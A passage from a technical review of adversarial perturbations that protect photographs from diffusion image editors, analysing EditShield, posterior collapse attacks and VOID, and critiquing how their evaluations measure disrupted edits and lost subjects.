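This explanation fits the architecture, but the example doesn't prove it. The shift might have destroyed the information about the girl, or left most of it intact and triggered a wrong response in the denoiser. Xue and colleagues' reconstruction test would help distinguish these possibilities. If decoding the shifted latent directly gave a recognisable girl with some artefacts, the denoiser must have made the substitution.

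Other edits fail differently. In one MagicBrush example, the background of the edited picture is full of blue noise. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of failure as successful protection.

### Tests on InstructPix2Pix

Chen and colleagues protected 2,000 source images from the InstructPix2Pix dataset and 1,000 from the test set of MagicBrush, a collection of edits annotated by hand. Both datasets supply an instruction for each image. The researchers tested the original InstructPix2Pix, based on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and a version trained further on MagicBrush. They always used the same random seed to edit the clean and protected copies of an image.

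The two main measures, CLIP image similarity and CLIP text-image direction similarity, were both lower with EditShield than with PhotoGuard or no protection. Chen and colleagues present these results as box plots and give no averages in the text, so we can tell the direction of the effect but not its exact size. They say they followed PhotoGuard's original settings but don't specify which of its two attacks they used. If those settings include the original perturbation budget of 16/255, EditShield achieved lower scores with a quarter of that budget.

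For peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM) they do give numbers:

| Editor | Protection | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | None | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| InstructPix2Pix | PhotoGuard | 4.06 | 0.11 |
| InstructPix2Pix | EditShield | 3.32 | 0.09 |
| InstructPix2Pix, trained on MagicBrush | None | 19.11 | 0.78 |
| InstructPix2Pix, trained on MagicBrush | PhotoGuard | 17.56 | 0.67 |
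| InstructPix2Pix, trained on MagicBrush | EditShield | 16.82 | 0.66 |

PSNR and SSIM both require a reference image, which is presumably the source image, since edits of unprotected images are also scored. For the MagicBrush version, the PSNR values mean that edits typically differ from the source by about 28 brightness steps without protection and 37 with EditShield. EditShield's SSIM is almost the same as PhotoGuard's.

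The values for the original InstructPix2Pix are hard to believe. A mid-grey square scores at least 6 decibels against any picture, because none of its pixels can be off by more than half the brightness range. An average of 4.11 decibels would mean that unprotected edits match their sources worse than a grey square does. A mistake in scaling the pixel values seems more likely than edits that bad. Until someone explains the figures, the gap between 4.11 and 3.32 is weak evidence for the protection.

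Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to score 100 pairs of source and edited images from 0 to 1 on how well each edit followed the instruction and how faithfully it kept the source's content. They report that the scores fell by a large amount under EditShield, with many more edits rated "poor" or "very poor".

In a survey, 50 people judged 20 pairs, giving one score that combined content, instruction-following and image quality. Most edits of protected images did not meet the requirements. The text gives no comparable result for unprotected images, although editors sometimes fail on those too. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) found in *VETO* that human raters rejected 11% to 41% of two much newer editors' edits of unprotected images, depending on the editor and the test set.

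Chen and colleagues tested whether the wording of an instruction matters by having ChatGPT write four synonymous versions of each one, such as "make it burn" for "make it on fire". Protected images still scored lower on both CLIP measures, as expected, since the latent shift is identical for every wording. In a separate test by type of edit, the effect was largest for added and replaced objects.

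An editor might also try to remove the perturbation. Chen and colleagues applied light smoothing, with a 2-pixel window, and JPEG compression at quality 80. EditShield still lowered both CLIP scores, and lowered them more with EOT. The JPEG result is more informative because $F$ contains a smoothing filter but no compression. EOT also helped slightly on unprocessed images.

EditShield varies the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and measures the median fall in the CLIP scores. It concludes that 4/255 is enough for a substantial effect.

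### No score isolates the subject's identity

EditShield attributes its protection to mismatched subjects, but none of these measures tests for a mismatched subject alone. CLIP image similarity falls when the girl disappears, but it can also fall when blue noise covers the background behind her. PSNR and SSIM compare pixels and local structure. GPT-4V's content score combines subject, style, content and image quality, and the human score combines even more factors. The evidence that subjects change comes mainly from the example pictures.

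Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, show how such scores can mislead. They edited protected copies of a portrait with the instruction "Let the person wear a hat" and compared each result with the edit of the unprotected portrait. The protection failed on one copy, which came back with a green hat. Because the hat in the unprotected edit was a different colour, the SSIM was only 0.746, against 0.869 for a copy on which the protection had worked, so by SSIM the failure looked like the better protection.

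They found a related problem with CLIP direction similarity. When the instruction was to turn someone's hair pink, the edit with the most pink scored highest, although the person in it was no longer recognisable. A perturbation that replaces the subject but still lets the edit follow the instruction could therefore leave this score unchanged or raise it. EditShield lowered the score in Chen and colleagues' tests, which suggests that it often disturbs the requested change as well as the subject.

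### One perturbation for many photographs

The 2023 preprint describes a different algorithm. Chen and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any image, so that people with many photographs would not need a separate optimisation for each. The program goes through a set of images 30 times, one image at a time. For each image, it adds the current pattern, calculates the gradient of the latent distance, divides that gradient by its length, takes a step and clips the pattern to the budget.

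The linear example shows why this could work. If the encoder is a matrix $W$, then $W(x+\delta) - Wx = W\delta$, which doesn't depend on the photograph $x$, so one pattern $\delta$ would shift the latent of every photograph equally. Real encoders aren't linear, so the best pattern differs from photograph to photograph, and a universal one can include only what those patterns have in common.

Chen and colleagues computed the pattern from 500 images for the InstructPix2Pix dataset and 250 for MagicBrush, a quarter of the number they protected in each case, so most of the protected images had no part in the optimisation. CLIP scores fell further as they increased the set from 5 to 200 images.

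A universal pattern is vulnerable because anyone who obtains one protected photograph and its original can subtract one from the other, recover most of the pattern and remove it from the other protected photographs.

The algorithm as printed would not run properly. It starts with a pattern of zeros, where the latent distance and its gradient are both zero, and then divides the gradient by its length, which is also zero. Adding a tiny constant to the divisor would avoid the error but leave the pattern at zero. The actual program must have included some randomness, perhaps a noisy start like the one in the 2024 version. Stable Diffusion's encoder can also draw its latent at random from a narrow distribution, which would be enough to start the search.

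The preprint also defines the budget of 4/255 as a limit on the total length of the perturbation, but its algorithm clips each pixel value separately. A limit of 4/255 on the total length would allow an average change of less than a hundredth of a brightness step per value in a 512 by 512 image, and saving the picture would erase it. The experiments presumably used the per-pixel limit.

The 2024 version replaced the universal pattern with individual perturbations and added EOT and the penalty on pixel changes, but its PSNR and SSIM values for EditShield are the same as the preprint's: 3.32 and 0.09 for InstructPix2Pix, and 16.82 and 0.66 for the MagicBrush version. The values without protection also match, as they should if the images and seeds stayed the same. Both versions describe the girl and the cartoon characters in the same words.

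Chen and colleagues don't comment on the match in either version. They may have carried the values over from the preprint, or they may already have used individual perturbations for that part of the earlier work. Four results could agree to two decimal places by chance, but that is unlikely with such different methods. It is unclear which algorithm produced the numbers and the cartoon example.

### Tests by other researchers

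Later groups have compared EditShield with their own methods, which also provides a check on the original results. Wang and colleagues tested it on InstructPix2Pix with portraits from a set of 2,000, 25 instructions and five random seeds. They used a face-recognition network to compare the person in the edit with the person in the source, which the original tests had not done. The score was 0.833 for unprotected portraits and 0.641 with EditShield; a lower score means the face is less recognisable.

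On average, EditShield therefore changes who appears in the picture. The standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.23, so the protection probably worked well on some edits and barely at all on others. The face score is also an imperfect measure, because some instructions, such as one for purple makeup, alter the face even when the edit works correctly.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack did slightly better than EditShield, at 0.590, which doesn't match Chen and colleagues' ranking. A plain untargeted encoder attack, essentially EditShield without the transformations or the penalty, reached 0.563. This would make sense if EOT weakens the protection on unprocessed pictures. But the difference could also come from the perturbation budget, because Wang and colleagues don't say which one they used for EditShield. They gave the other methods 0.02, about 5/255, and wrote that EditShield has no default budget,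 although Chen and colleagues state one.

The ranking reversed when they processed the protected portraits before editing:

| Processing before the edit | Face similarity, PhotoGuard | Face similarity, EditShield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.585 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.804 | 0.763 |
| Rotation by up to 10 degrees | 0.719 | 0.663 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.780 | 0.645 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.782 | 0.713 |
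| JPEG, quality 60 | 0.786 | 0.744 |

EditShield kept more of its effect under every kind of processing, which supports the use of EOT. The advantage was clearest for light compression. Blur still removed most of the protection, even though Chen and colleagues optimised against a blur with the same settings.

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) also reports a strong effect for EditShield in a retest on InstructPix2Pix with 100 pairs from MagicBrush.

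Grebe and colleagues moved EditShield's objective to two recent open editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. They optimised the perturbations against each editor's own encoder, with 100 steps instead of 30, and tried five budgets. For each combination of method, editor and benchmark they then chose the budget that best balanced failed edits against visible damage to the photograph. Human raters judged whether the edits succeeded:

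| Editor | Test set | Budget | Successful edits, unprotected | Successful edits, EditShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | AnyEdit | 8/255 | 67% | 14% |
| FLUX.2 | EditBench | 8/255 | 66% | 20% |
| FLUX.2 | VetoBench, same scene | 8/255 | 89% | 13% |
| FLUX.2 | VetoBench, new scene | 8/255 | 89% | 6% |
| FIBO-Edit | AnyEdit | 32/255 | 65% | 23% |
| FIBO-Edit | EditBench | 32/255 | 80% | 47% |
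| FIBO-Edit | VetoBench, same scene | 32/255 | 86% | 38% |
| FIBO-Edit | VetoBench, new scene | 32/255 | 59% | 29% |

Pushing the latent away from its original position still ruins most edits on FLUX.2, so the approach does not depend on a quirk of Stable Diffusion v1, but it took twice the perturbation budget that Chen and colleagues used. Grebe and colleagues' own method, which disrupts the editor's attention to the source image, did about as well or better on FLUX.2 at 4/255. Their raters counted an edit as a failure if it lost the subject's identity, but also if it did not fulfil the request, made a large unintended change or contained an obvious artefact, so these figures don't isolate subject mismatch either.

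FIBO-Edit was much harder to disrupt. Nearly half of the EditBench edits succeeded even at 32/255, a budget that visibly damages the photograph. One possible reason is that FIBO-Edit uses a vision-language model to describe the source picture and the planned edit in detail, and adds the description to the instruction. In InstructPix2Pix, only the latent carried the information that the picture showed a girl, whereas FIBO-Edit may also have the word "girl" in its text input. A perturbation aimed at the image encoder would not necessarily change that text.

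## Additions, replacements, background changes and style changes compared

The owner of a photograph can't control which edit a stranger will ask for, so a protection that stops only some kinds of edit leaves a gap. Chen and colleagues checked EditShield for such a gap by trying four kinds of instruction on protected photographs. The protection degraded all four kinds of edit, and they report that it degraded edits to objects most. That ranking may depend as much on how they measured the damage as on the perturbation.

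### EditShield's test by type of edit

Chen and colleagues took four types of edit from MagicBrush: adding an object, replacing an object, changing the background and transferring a style. They picked 100 images at random, edited them with and without protection, and calculated CLIP image similarity and CLIP text-image direction similarity.

Scores were lower with EditShield for every type of edit on both measures. Chen and colleagues write that the protection was more effective for additions and replacements, which they attribute to EditShield causing mismatched subjects. They present the scores as box plots but give no medians or significance test, so they don't state how much the protection differed between edit types.

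It's also unclear how many edits of each type were tested. The description suggests that every image received all four types, which would give 100 edits per type, but it could also mean that each image received only one, which would give about 25. If the fall in similarity had a standard deviation of 0.15 across images (an invented figure), the average fall would have a standard error of 0.015 with 100 edits and 0.03 with 25. With only 25 edits per type, a difference of 0.05 between two types could easily be due to chance.

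The 2023 preprint by Chen and colleagues describes the same test and reaches the same conclusion in almost the same words, although its method used one universal perturbation for all images. If they ran the test twice, the ranking held for two different algorithms, which would make it more credible. But the two versions also report identical PSNR and SSIM values, so Chen and colleagues may have run the test only once.

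### What subject mismatch would predict

*What Changed?* (2025), which proposes a way of detecting errors in edited images, gives a definition that helps here. It treats an image as a set of objects $o_1, \ldots, o_n$. A correct addition produces

$$\{o_1, \ldots, o_n\} \cup \{o_{n+1}\}$$

so everything in the source should still be there, along with one new object. If the girl in the photograph has disappeared after someone asked for a hat, the edit has plainly gone wrong.

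This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for additions, but the same reasoning applies to background and style changes. Someone who changes the background behind a dog wants to keep the dog, and someone who turns a girl into a cartoon wants a cartoon of that girl. Replacement is the exception, because a successful replacement may remove the main subject.

| Type of edit | Example | Should the main subject survive? | How much of the picture should change? |
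|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "add fireworks to the sky" | Yes | A small part |
| Replacement | "replace the dog with a cat" | Not if it is the thing replaced | One region |
| Background change | Put the dog on a beach | Yes | Most of the surroundings |
| Style change | "turn into a cartoon" | Yes, in the new style | Everything |

Chen and colleagues found additions and replacements together at the top of the ranking. Successful edits of both types leave most of the picture unchanged, so the grouping fits the last column of the table better than the third. If losing the subject explained the ranking, additions, background changes and style changes should suffer alike, and replacements should differ from them. Their best-known example, in which a girl vanished under a style instruction, is also evidence against the idea that subject mismatch is specific to object edits.

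The ranking could also reflect a real difference in whether the editor has to locate something in the image. It has to find a person's head to add a hat, and find a dog to replace it, but a watercolour effect applies everywhere. If the shifted latent makes objects hard to locate, object edits would have additional errors, such as a cat in the wrong place or a hat that isn't on anyone's head. Chen and colleagues didn't measure where the new objects landed, so their scores can't distinguish these errors from a general loss of resemblance to the source.

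### Falls from different starting points

CLIP image similarity compares the edited image with the source photograph. A successful addition changes little of the photograph, so its score is high without a perturbation, and a perturbation can lower it a lot. The score for a successful style change is low even without a perturbation, because the edit alters the whole picture.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Assume that two unrelated pictures would typically score 0.50.

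| | Addition | Style change |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to source, unprotected edit | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Similarity to source, protected edit | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Fall | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of the possible fall to 0.50 | 50% | 67% |

Whether protection looks stronger against the addition or the style change depends on how the fall in score is measured. The addition's score falls by twice as many points, but the style change's score falls further as a share of the distance to an unrelated picture (two thirds, compared with half for the addition). The scores alone are not enough to determine which measure is right.

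Neither version shows how far the protected edit is from the edit the stranger would otherwise have got. CLIP similarity is the cosine of an angle, and in the addition the unprotected edit is 26 degrees from the source and the protected edit 46 degrees. The angle between the two edits could be anything from 20 degrees, if they lie on the same side of the source, to 71 degrees, if they lie on opposite sides, which corresponds to a similarity between 0.94 and 0.32. For the style change, the same calculation gives a range from 0.99 to −0.28. The protected and unprotected edits could therefore have a similarity of 0.75 in both cases, even though similarity to the source falls twice as much in one case as in the other.

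CLIP text-image direction similarity is more sensitive to disturbances for additions than for style changes. An addition usually moves the image a shorter distance in CLIP's space, so the same disturbance changes the direction of that move more.

Treat the space as flat for a rough calculation. With the invented similarities above, the unprotected addition moves the picture by $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.90} \approx 0.45$, and the unprotected style change by $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.65} \approx 0.84$. Now let the perturbation push both edits by a further 0.5, at right angles to the original move and to the direction of the text. A move of length $m$ then keeps this fraction of its score:

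$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + 0.5^2}}$$

Under a disturbance of the same size, the addition keeps 67% of its starting value and the style change keeps 86%. If both started at 0.30, the addition would fall to 0.20 and the style change to 0.26.

The calculation assumes that the captions stay fixed, but Chen and colleagues generated theirs from the edited pictures, so a caption could change with the disturbance and hide some of it. Agreement between the two measures is also weaker confirmation than it appears, because both tend to give better scores to edits that change the picture least.

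Even if EditShield disrupted all four types of edit equally, one would expect these measures to fall more for additions and replacements. This does not prove that the disruption is equal.

### What a fair comparison needs

The obvious remedy is to compare the protected edit directly with the unprotected one, as edit LPIPS does. If the protection fails completely, the score then shows no difference, whatever the type of edit. Every photograph should also receive every type of edit, because otherwise the comparison might be between portraits with added hats and landscapes in watercolour. Each edit also needs several seeds, since a single seed can happen to produce a poor edit of an unprotected photograph.

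Even this comparison is biased, possibly in the opposite direction. Two edits that add a hat share nearly all of the original photograph, so their edit LPIPS stays low unless something else goes wrong, while two watercolours of the same girl can differ in every brushstroke. One useful control would be to edit the photograph after adding random noise of the same strength as the perturbation. If random noise also changes watercolours more than it changes hats, part of the difference between edit types comes from the editor's instability. This matters because random noise alone changed the edits a great deal in tests by Zhang and colleagues, though at a much larger budget than EditShield's.

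The claim about mismatched subjects needs a direct test of the subject. For each type of edit $k$, one could calculate

$$L_k = \frac{\text{edits where the subject survives without protection but not with it}}{\text{edits where the subject survives without protection}}$$

A face-recognition network could check whether the same person is still there, and human raters could judge other subjects. Both counts exclude edits that lose the subject even without the perturbation. For replacements, the test would have to track something that should stay, such as the lawn or the dog's owner.

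The experiments in *SPIN* come close to this design. The test set has 500 images with six instructions each, making 3,000 combinations. The researchers edited the clean and protected copies of each image with the same instruction and the same noise. The optimisation had not used the noise seeds or five of the six instructions. Two vision-language models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, then had to agree on whether each protected edit had failed.

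The main results are separated by whether the instruction was used in the optimisation, not by type of edit, but they still limit how resistant a common type could be to the protection. On InstructPix2Pix, the protection succeeded against 91% of edits with new instructions. If one type made up a fifth of those edits, the protection must have succeeded against at least 55% of that type, even if the other 9% of edits all belonged to it. The protection could still have failed against almost all edits of a rare type.

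A split by edit type would be feasible, at least for the original instructions, because the images come from *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), a dataset that labels each edit by type. The labels distinguish adding an object from replacing one, and changing the background from changing the season, weather or artistic style. The dataset has plenty of single-turn examples, including 14,830 background changes and 15,285 strong style transfers. Someone would still have to label the five extra instructions for each image.

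The criterion for success would also need to change. *SPIN* counts a protected edit as a failure if it doesn't follow the instruction or if its quality is substantially degraded. A clean, attractive cartoon of the wrong girl might meet neither condition and so count as unharmed, even though the protection had worked by EditShield's standard.

### Background prompts that leave out the subject

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* includes a test restricted to background edits. Its method uses one perturbation for all photographs, which makes the editor treat each one as a picture of something else. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in image-to-image mode, a form of SDEdit. They measured each edit's similarity to the source and the edit LPIPS, and averaged the results over ten seeds.

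Their main test set has 50 generated images for each of ten subjects, with two prompts per subject. The first prompt is always a replacement, such as "A photo of a truck" for a picture of a bus. They describe the second as a background edit, but only six of the ten are, such as "A bus in the desert". The other four add a ball next to a dog, a hat on a man, a horse beside a zebra and a sheep beside a horse. The scores combine ten replacement prompts, six background prompts and four addition prompts, with no separate figures for each type.

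One additional test used background prompts without the noun naming the subject, such as "at the beach" in place of "A woman at the beach". Another used long descriptions that GPT-4 expanded from the original prompts. The table compares the protections under the original, shortened and expanded prompts. Semantic Attack, one of the methods compared, disrupts the denoiser's attention to the words of the prompt.

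| Protection | Fall in similarity to source, long prompts | Fall, short mixed prompts | Fall, background prompts without noun | Edit LPIPS, short mixed prompts | Edit LPIPS, background prompts without noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.584 | 0.555 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.552 | 0.545 |
| Semantic Attack | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 0.490 | 0.476 |
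| Universal perturbation | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.559 |

All four protections damaged the background edits without a noun more than the mixed edits when damage was measured by similarity to the source, but less when it was measured by edit LPIPS. PSNR and SSIM between the protected and unprotected edits gave the same ranking as LPIPS.

Unprotected edits also differed in their similarity to the source, which was 0.744 with the mixed prompts and 0.668 with the background prompts. The mixed prompts scored higher even though half of them ask for a different subject, probably because the editor ran at a strength of 0.8, where the standard noise schedule multiplies the source latent by only about 0.19. With so little of the photograph left, a prompt that says "at the beach" gives the editor little indication that the picture should include a woman, so the edit often omits her even without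 a perturbation.

This could also explain why the measures conflict. If the unprotected edit is already an empty beach, the protected edit may be a similar beach built from the same noise. Where a trace of the woman survives, it comes only from the latent, which the perturbation attacks. Similarity to the source would then fall further, while the two edits would be closer together. This is a guess, since the published averages don't show how often the subject survived.

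The long prompts support the idea that wording matters. They ask for the same edits as the short ones, so the mix of edit types is the same, but similarity to the source fell less under every protection. When the text determines more of the picture, the perturbation can change less of it. The difference between long and short prompts is negligible for PhotoGuard's encoder attack (0.065 against 0.067), but for its diffusion attack the fall was smaller by almost half.

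An effect of wording could be mistaken for an effect of edit type. "Change the background to a beach" and "put the woman on a beach" request nearly the same picture, but only the second names the woman. Chen and colleagues don't say in their main text how they phrased their instructions for each type. If their background instructions named the subject more often than their additions did, that alone might have made background changes look more resistant.

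It's hard to say whether the background results agree with EditShield's ranking. On the measure closest to Chen and colleagues' own, the perturbations disrupted background edits more than a mix of mostly object edits, the opposite of what they found. But the editor was an image-to-image model working from descriptions, and the background prompts lacked a noun that most of the others had. Running the six background prompts with their nouns, and reporting them separately from the replacements, would fix the second problem.

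### Snow and watercolour

*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested SRIM, a perturbation designed to survive the resizing of large photographs. The tests used two instructions throughout, "Turn this photo into a watercolor painting" and "Make it snowy winter". The first is a style change. The second doesn't fit any of EditShield's four types well, since snow alters the ground, the light and perhaps people's clothes, while the scene should stay recognisable. *Pico-Banana-400K* has a separate category for seasonal changes.

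Guo and colleagues compared protected edits with unprotected ones from the same seed, using 160 photographs and four editors, so their scores don't suffer from EditShield's baseline problem. On InstructPix2Pix, the average edit LPIPS was 0.332, and PhotoGuard's was 0.173 when they computed it at a fixed resolution of about one megapixel. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that perturbations affect edits to the whole picture as well as to objects.

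All the published tables average the two instructions together, so they don't show which was affected more. An LPIPS of 0.33 could mean 0.33 for each, or 0.50 for watercolours and 0.16 for snow. The test also included no additions or replacements, so its results can't be used to rank whole-picture edits against object edits.

The protections appear to have less effect on the same edits when measured with CLIP. On InstructPix2Pix, the CLIP similarity between protected and unprotected edits was still 0.932 with SRIM, compared with 0.960 for the fixed-resolution version of PhotoGuard. The score probably stays high because both edits contain the requested snow or watercolour style, even when the rest of the picture differs. For additions, it also stays high despite differences, because both edits contain most of the original photograph.

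Guo and colleagues also report that FLUX.2-dev, the largest editor they tested, sometimes responds to "Make it snowy winter" by generating a new scene instead of editing the photograph. They kept these cases in the averages for all methods. Such cases can distort the score in either direction. If the editor invents a new scene for both the protected and unprotected copies, the two results may look alike, and the protection appears to have failed even though neither result shows the original place. If the editor invents a new scene only for the protected copy, the score is high, but the perturbation may only have triggered something the editor often does anyway. The loss rate $L_k$ would leave out the first case, and repeating the edit with several seeds would show how common the second one is.

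## The posterior collapse attack: the encoder's variance and transfer between models

A variational autoencoder's encoder produces a probability distribution, with a mean and a variance, for each latent value. The encoder attacks described so far treat a photograph's latent as one fixed array of numbers, but two groups have built attacks on the distribution. They also tested whether a perturbation made for one model works on another.

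### A mean and a variance for every latent value

For each latent value $z_i$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. A program can use the mean as the latent, or it can draw a random value around the mean:

$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i n_i$$

where $n_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. For a 512 by 512 photograph, the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1 outputs 16,384 means and 16,384 variances.

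The training penalty keeps latents from spreading too widely by pulling these distributions towards a fixed one, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If it dominates the training loss, the encoder may output the same distribution for every image, so the latent carries no information about the image. Researchers call this failure posterior collapse.

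In *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024) deliberately cause a similar collapse in a trained encoder, one photograph at a time. Their perturbation pulls the distribution $q$ of every latent value towards a target $p^*$ with mean 0 and a variance $v$ that they choose.

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln q(z) - \ln p^*(z)$ when $z$ comes from $q$. For one latent value,

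$$\ln q(z) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \ln p^*(z) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v) - \frac{z^2}{2v}$$

Under $q$, the average of $(z-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average of $z^2$ is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. Substituting these and summing over all $d$ latent values gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

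PGD then looks for the perturbation that makes this loss as small as possible within the budget.

In the main experiments $v$ is $10^{-8}$, so the fraction dominates the loss. For example, if a latent value had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, the mean would contribute 50 million to the loss, the variance half a million, and the other terms less than 10. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the size of the loss doesn't affect it. If the variances are small, as one would expect from the mild penalty in Stable Diffusion's training, the attack therefore amounts to minimising $\|\mu(x+\delta)\|_2^2$. This is a targeted encoder attack like PhotoGuard's, but with an array of zeros as the target.

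The paper's comparison of settings fits this reading. With $v = 1$, the variance influences the loss much more, and the attack was weaker by most measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt, for example, the edit LPIPS was 0.593, compared with 0.619 for $v = 10^{-8}$.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5

Guo and colleagues protected 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255 and 40 PGD steps, and used the same settings for AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist and score distillation. They compared edits of the protected photographs with edits of the clean ones. The original PhotoGuard experiments used five times as many steps. The table gives edit LPIPS followed by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where higher values mean more disruption. Results on 1.4 were almost the same.

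| Protection | Empty prompt | Caption of the photograph | "add some snow" | "apply sunset lighting" | "make it like a watercolor painting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.501 / 150 | 0.500 / 92 | 0.510 / 140 | 0.532 / 145 | 0.523 / 167 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.563 / 148 | 0.559 / 91 | 0.573 / 128 | 0.582 / 152 | 0.552 / 112 |
| Mist | 0.559 / 148 | 0.555 / 89 | 0.569 / 127 | 0.579 / 150 | 0.546 / 111 |
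| Score distillation | 0.501 / 153 | 0.503 / 99 | 0.510 / 145 | 0.528 / 149 | 0.524 / 171 |
| Posterior collapse | 0.617 / 135 | 0.599 / 69 | 0.620 / 154 | 0.639 / 115 | 0.605 / 130 |

Posterior collapse has the highest edit LPIPS for every prompt, but it has the highest FID only for the snow prompt and the lowest FID of the five methods for three other prompts. Guo and colleagues describe their method as superior overall, but the FID results don't support that claim.

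The two measures can disagree because LPIPS compares pairs of pictures, while FID compares whole sets. If a perturbation replaces a pineapple with a tree, the edit is far from its counterpart, but the set may still look like ordinary photographs. A perturbation that leaves the pineapple in place and covers every picture with the same texture could have the opposite effect. In one of the study's examples, the other protections left recognisable pineapples, while posterior collapse produced rubble, meaningless patterns and trees. This looks like subject mismatch, which none of the study's scores measure. The models were also trained on captions, so their results for "add some snow" are weak evidence about editors trained to follow commands.

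The latents didn't fully collapse. Guo and colleagues also decoded the protected photographs' latents without running the denoiser. These reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.6 decibels against the originals, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 brightness steps. The ratio was 22.7 for PhotoGuard and 29.1 for clean photographs. A latent of zeros would decode to a nearly uniform picture, which would typically score only 12 or 13 decibels. Much of the photograph must therefore have survived in the latent, so the denoiser probably contributed to failures as complete as the pineapple's.

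The method needs little time and memory because it uses only the encoder, which has 3.39% of the model's parameters. Processing a 512 by 512 photograph on a consumer graphics card takes 5.9 seconds and 6.7 GB of memory.

### The same loss with the sign reversed

Guo and colleagues call the version above PCA−. They also tested PCA+, which maximises the loss with $v = 1$. PCA+ is meant instead to keep the edited image close to the source photograph, so that the requested change doesn't happen.

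Guo and colleagues argue that PCA+ drives both the means and the variances towards infinity, into a region the denoiser never saw in training. This is right for the means, but for the variances it depends on where they start. With $v = 1$, the variance's part of the loss is

$$\tfrac12(\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$$

This has its minimum at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and rises on both sides. Gradient ascent from a variance of 0.01 would therefore shrink the variance, narrowing the distribution instead of spreading it out.

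Setting $v$ to $10^{-8}$ instead of 1 reverses the direction in which the attack pushes any variance between those two values, but made almost no difference. With an empty prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the FID between sources and edits was 109 with $v = 1$ and 112 with $v = 10^{-8}$. The means probably account for most of the effect in PCA+ as well.

It's hard to tell from the scores whether PCA+ blocks edits. For "add some snow", the FID between sources and edits was 112 with PCA+, 168 to 208 with the other protections, and 79 with no protection. PCA+ kept edits closer to the source than the other protections did, but its edits were also the closest to the unprotected edits (an FID of 86, against 127 to 154 for the others). A perturbation that had little effect would produce the same pattern. The best evidence for blocking is an example in which the snow did not appear.

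### VOID and the sensitivity of the variance

*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks the variance directly by maximising $\sum_i \sigma_i(x+\delta)$, so that a program that samples a latent from the encoder's distribution gets a very noisy one. Another term in the objective weakens the prompt's influence on the denoiser, and a mask restricts the perturbation to textured areas, where people are less likely to notice it.

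They chose the variance after estimating how sensitive each output of the encoder is. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is an upper limit on how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. For the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1, Qiu and colleagues report 5.59 for the variance output and 0.67 for the mean. The averages over five encoders are 6.46 and 0.78. They conclude that the mean output weakens perturbations, and that earlier protections fail partly because they rely on it.

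Latent values can change more than pixel values even when the constant is below 1, because the latent has 48 times fewer values than the photograph. If the constant refers to ordinary Euclidean distance, and every pixel value changes by 4/255, the typical latent value can move by up to $0.67 \times \sqrt{48}$, or about 4.6, times as much. Xue and colleagues observed amplification of up to ten times, which suggests that 0.67 is an estimate from sampled images rather than the true maximum, unless the two groups scaled the latents differently.

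A larger constant does not necessarily have a larger effect on the picture. A tenfold increase in $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.01 hardly matters to latent values with a typical size of 1. Stable Diffusion's encoder outputs the logarithm of the variance, so an increase of 10 in that output multiplies $\sigma$ by about 148. This exponential relationship may explain the strength of VOID better than the eightfold difference between the constants does.

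Qiu and colleagues also argue that the noise added during editing masks protections. They estimate that about 20% of the perturbation's signal remains at step 700 of 1,000. Under the standard noise schedule, about 29% remains at that step, and the figure doesn't fall to 20% until nearly step 800. The photograph's latent shrinks by the same factor, so the perturbation weakens relative to the noise but not relative to the photograph.

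The noising formula also shrinks the variance attack's random part $\sigma n$, because $\sigma n$ is in the latent before the program adds noise. At step 700 the formula multiplies the latent by 0.29 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, so $\sigma$ would have to reach about $0.96/0.29 \approx 3.3$ for the random part to match the fresh noise. VOID must therefore succeed by making $\sigma$ very large.

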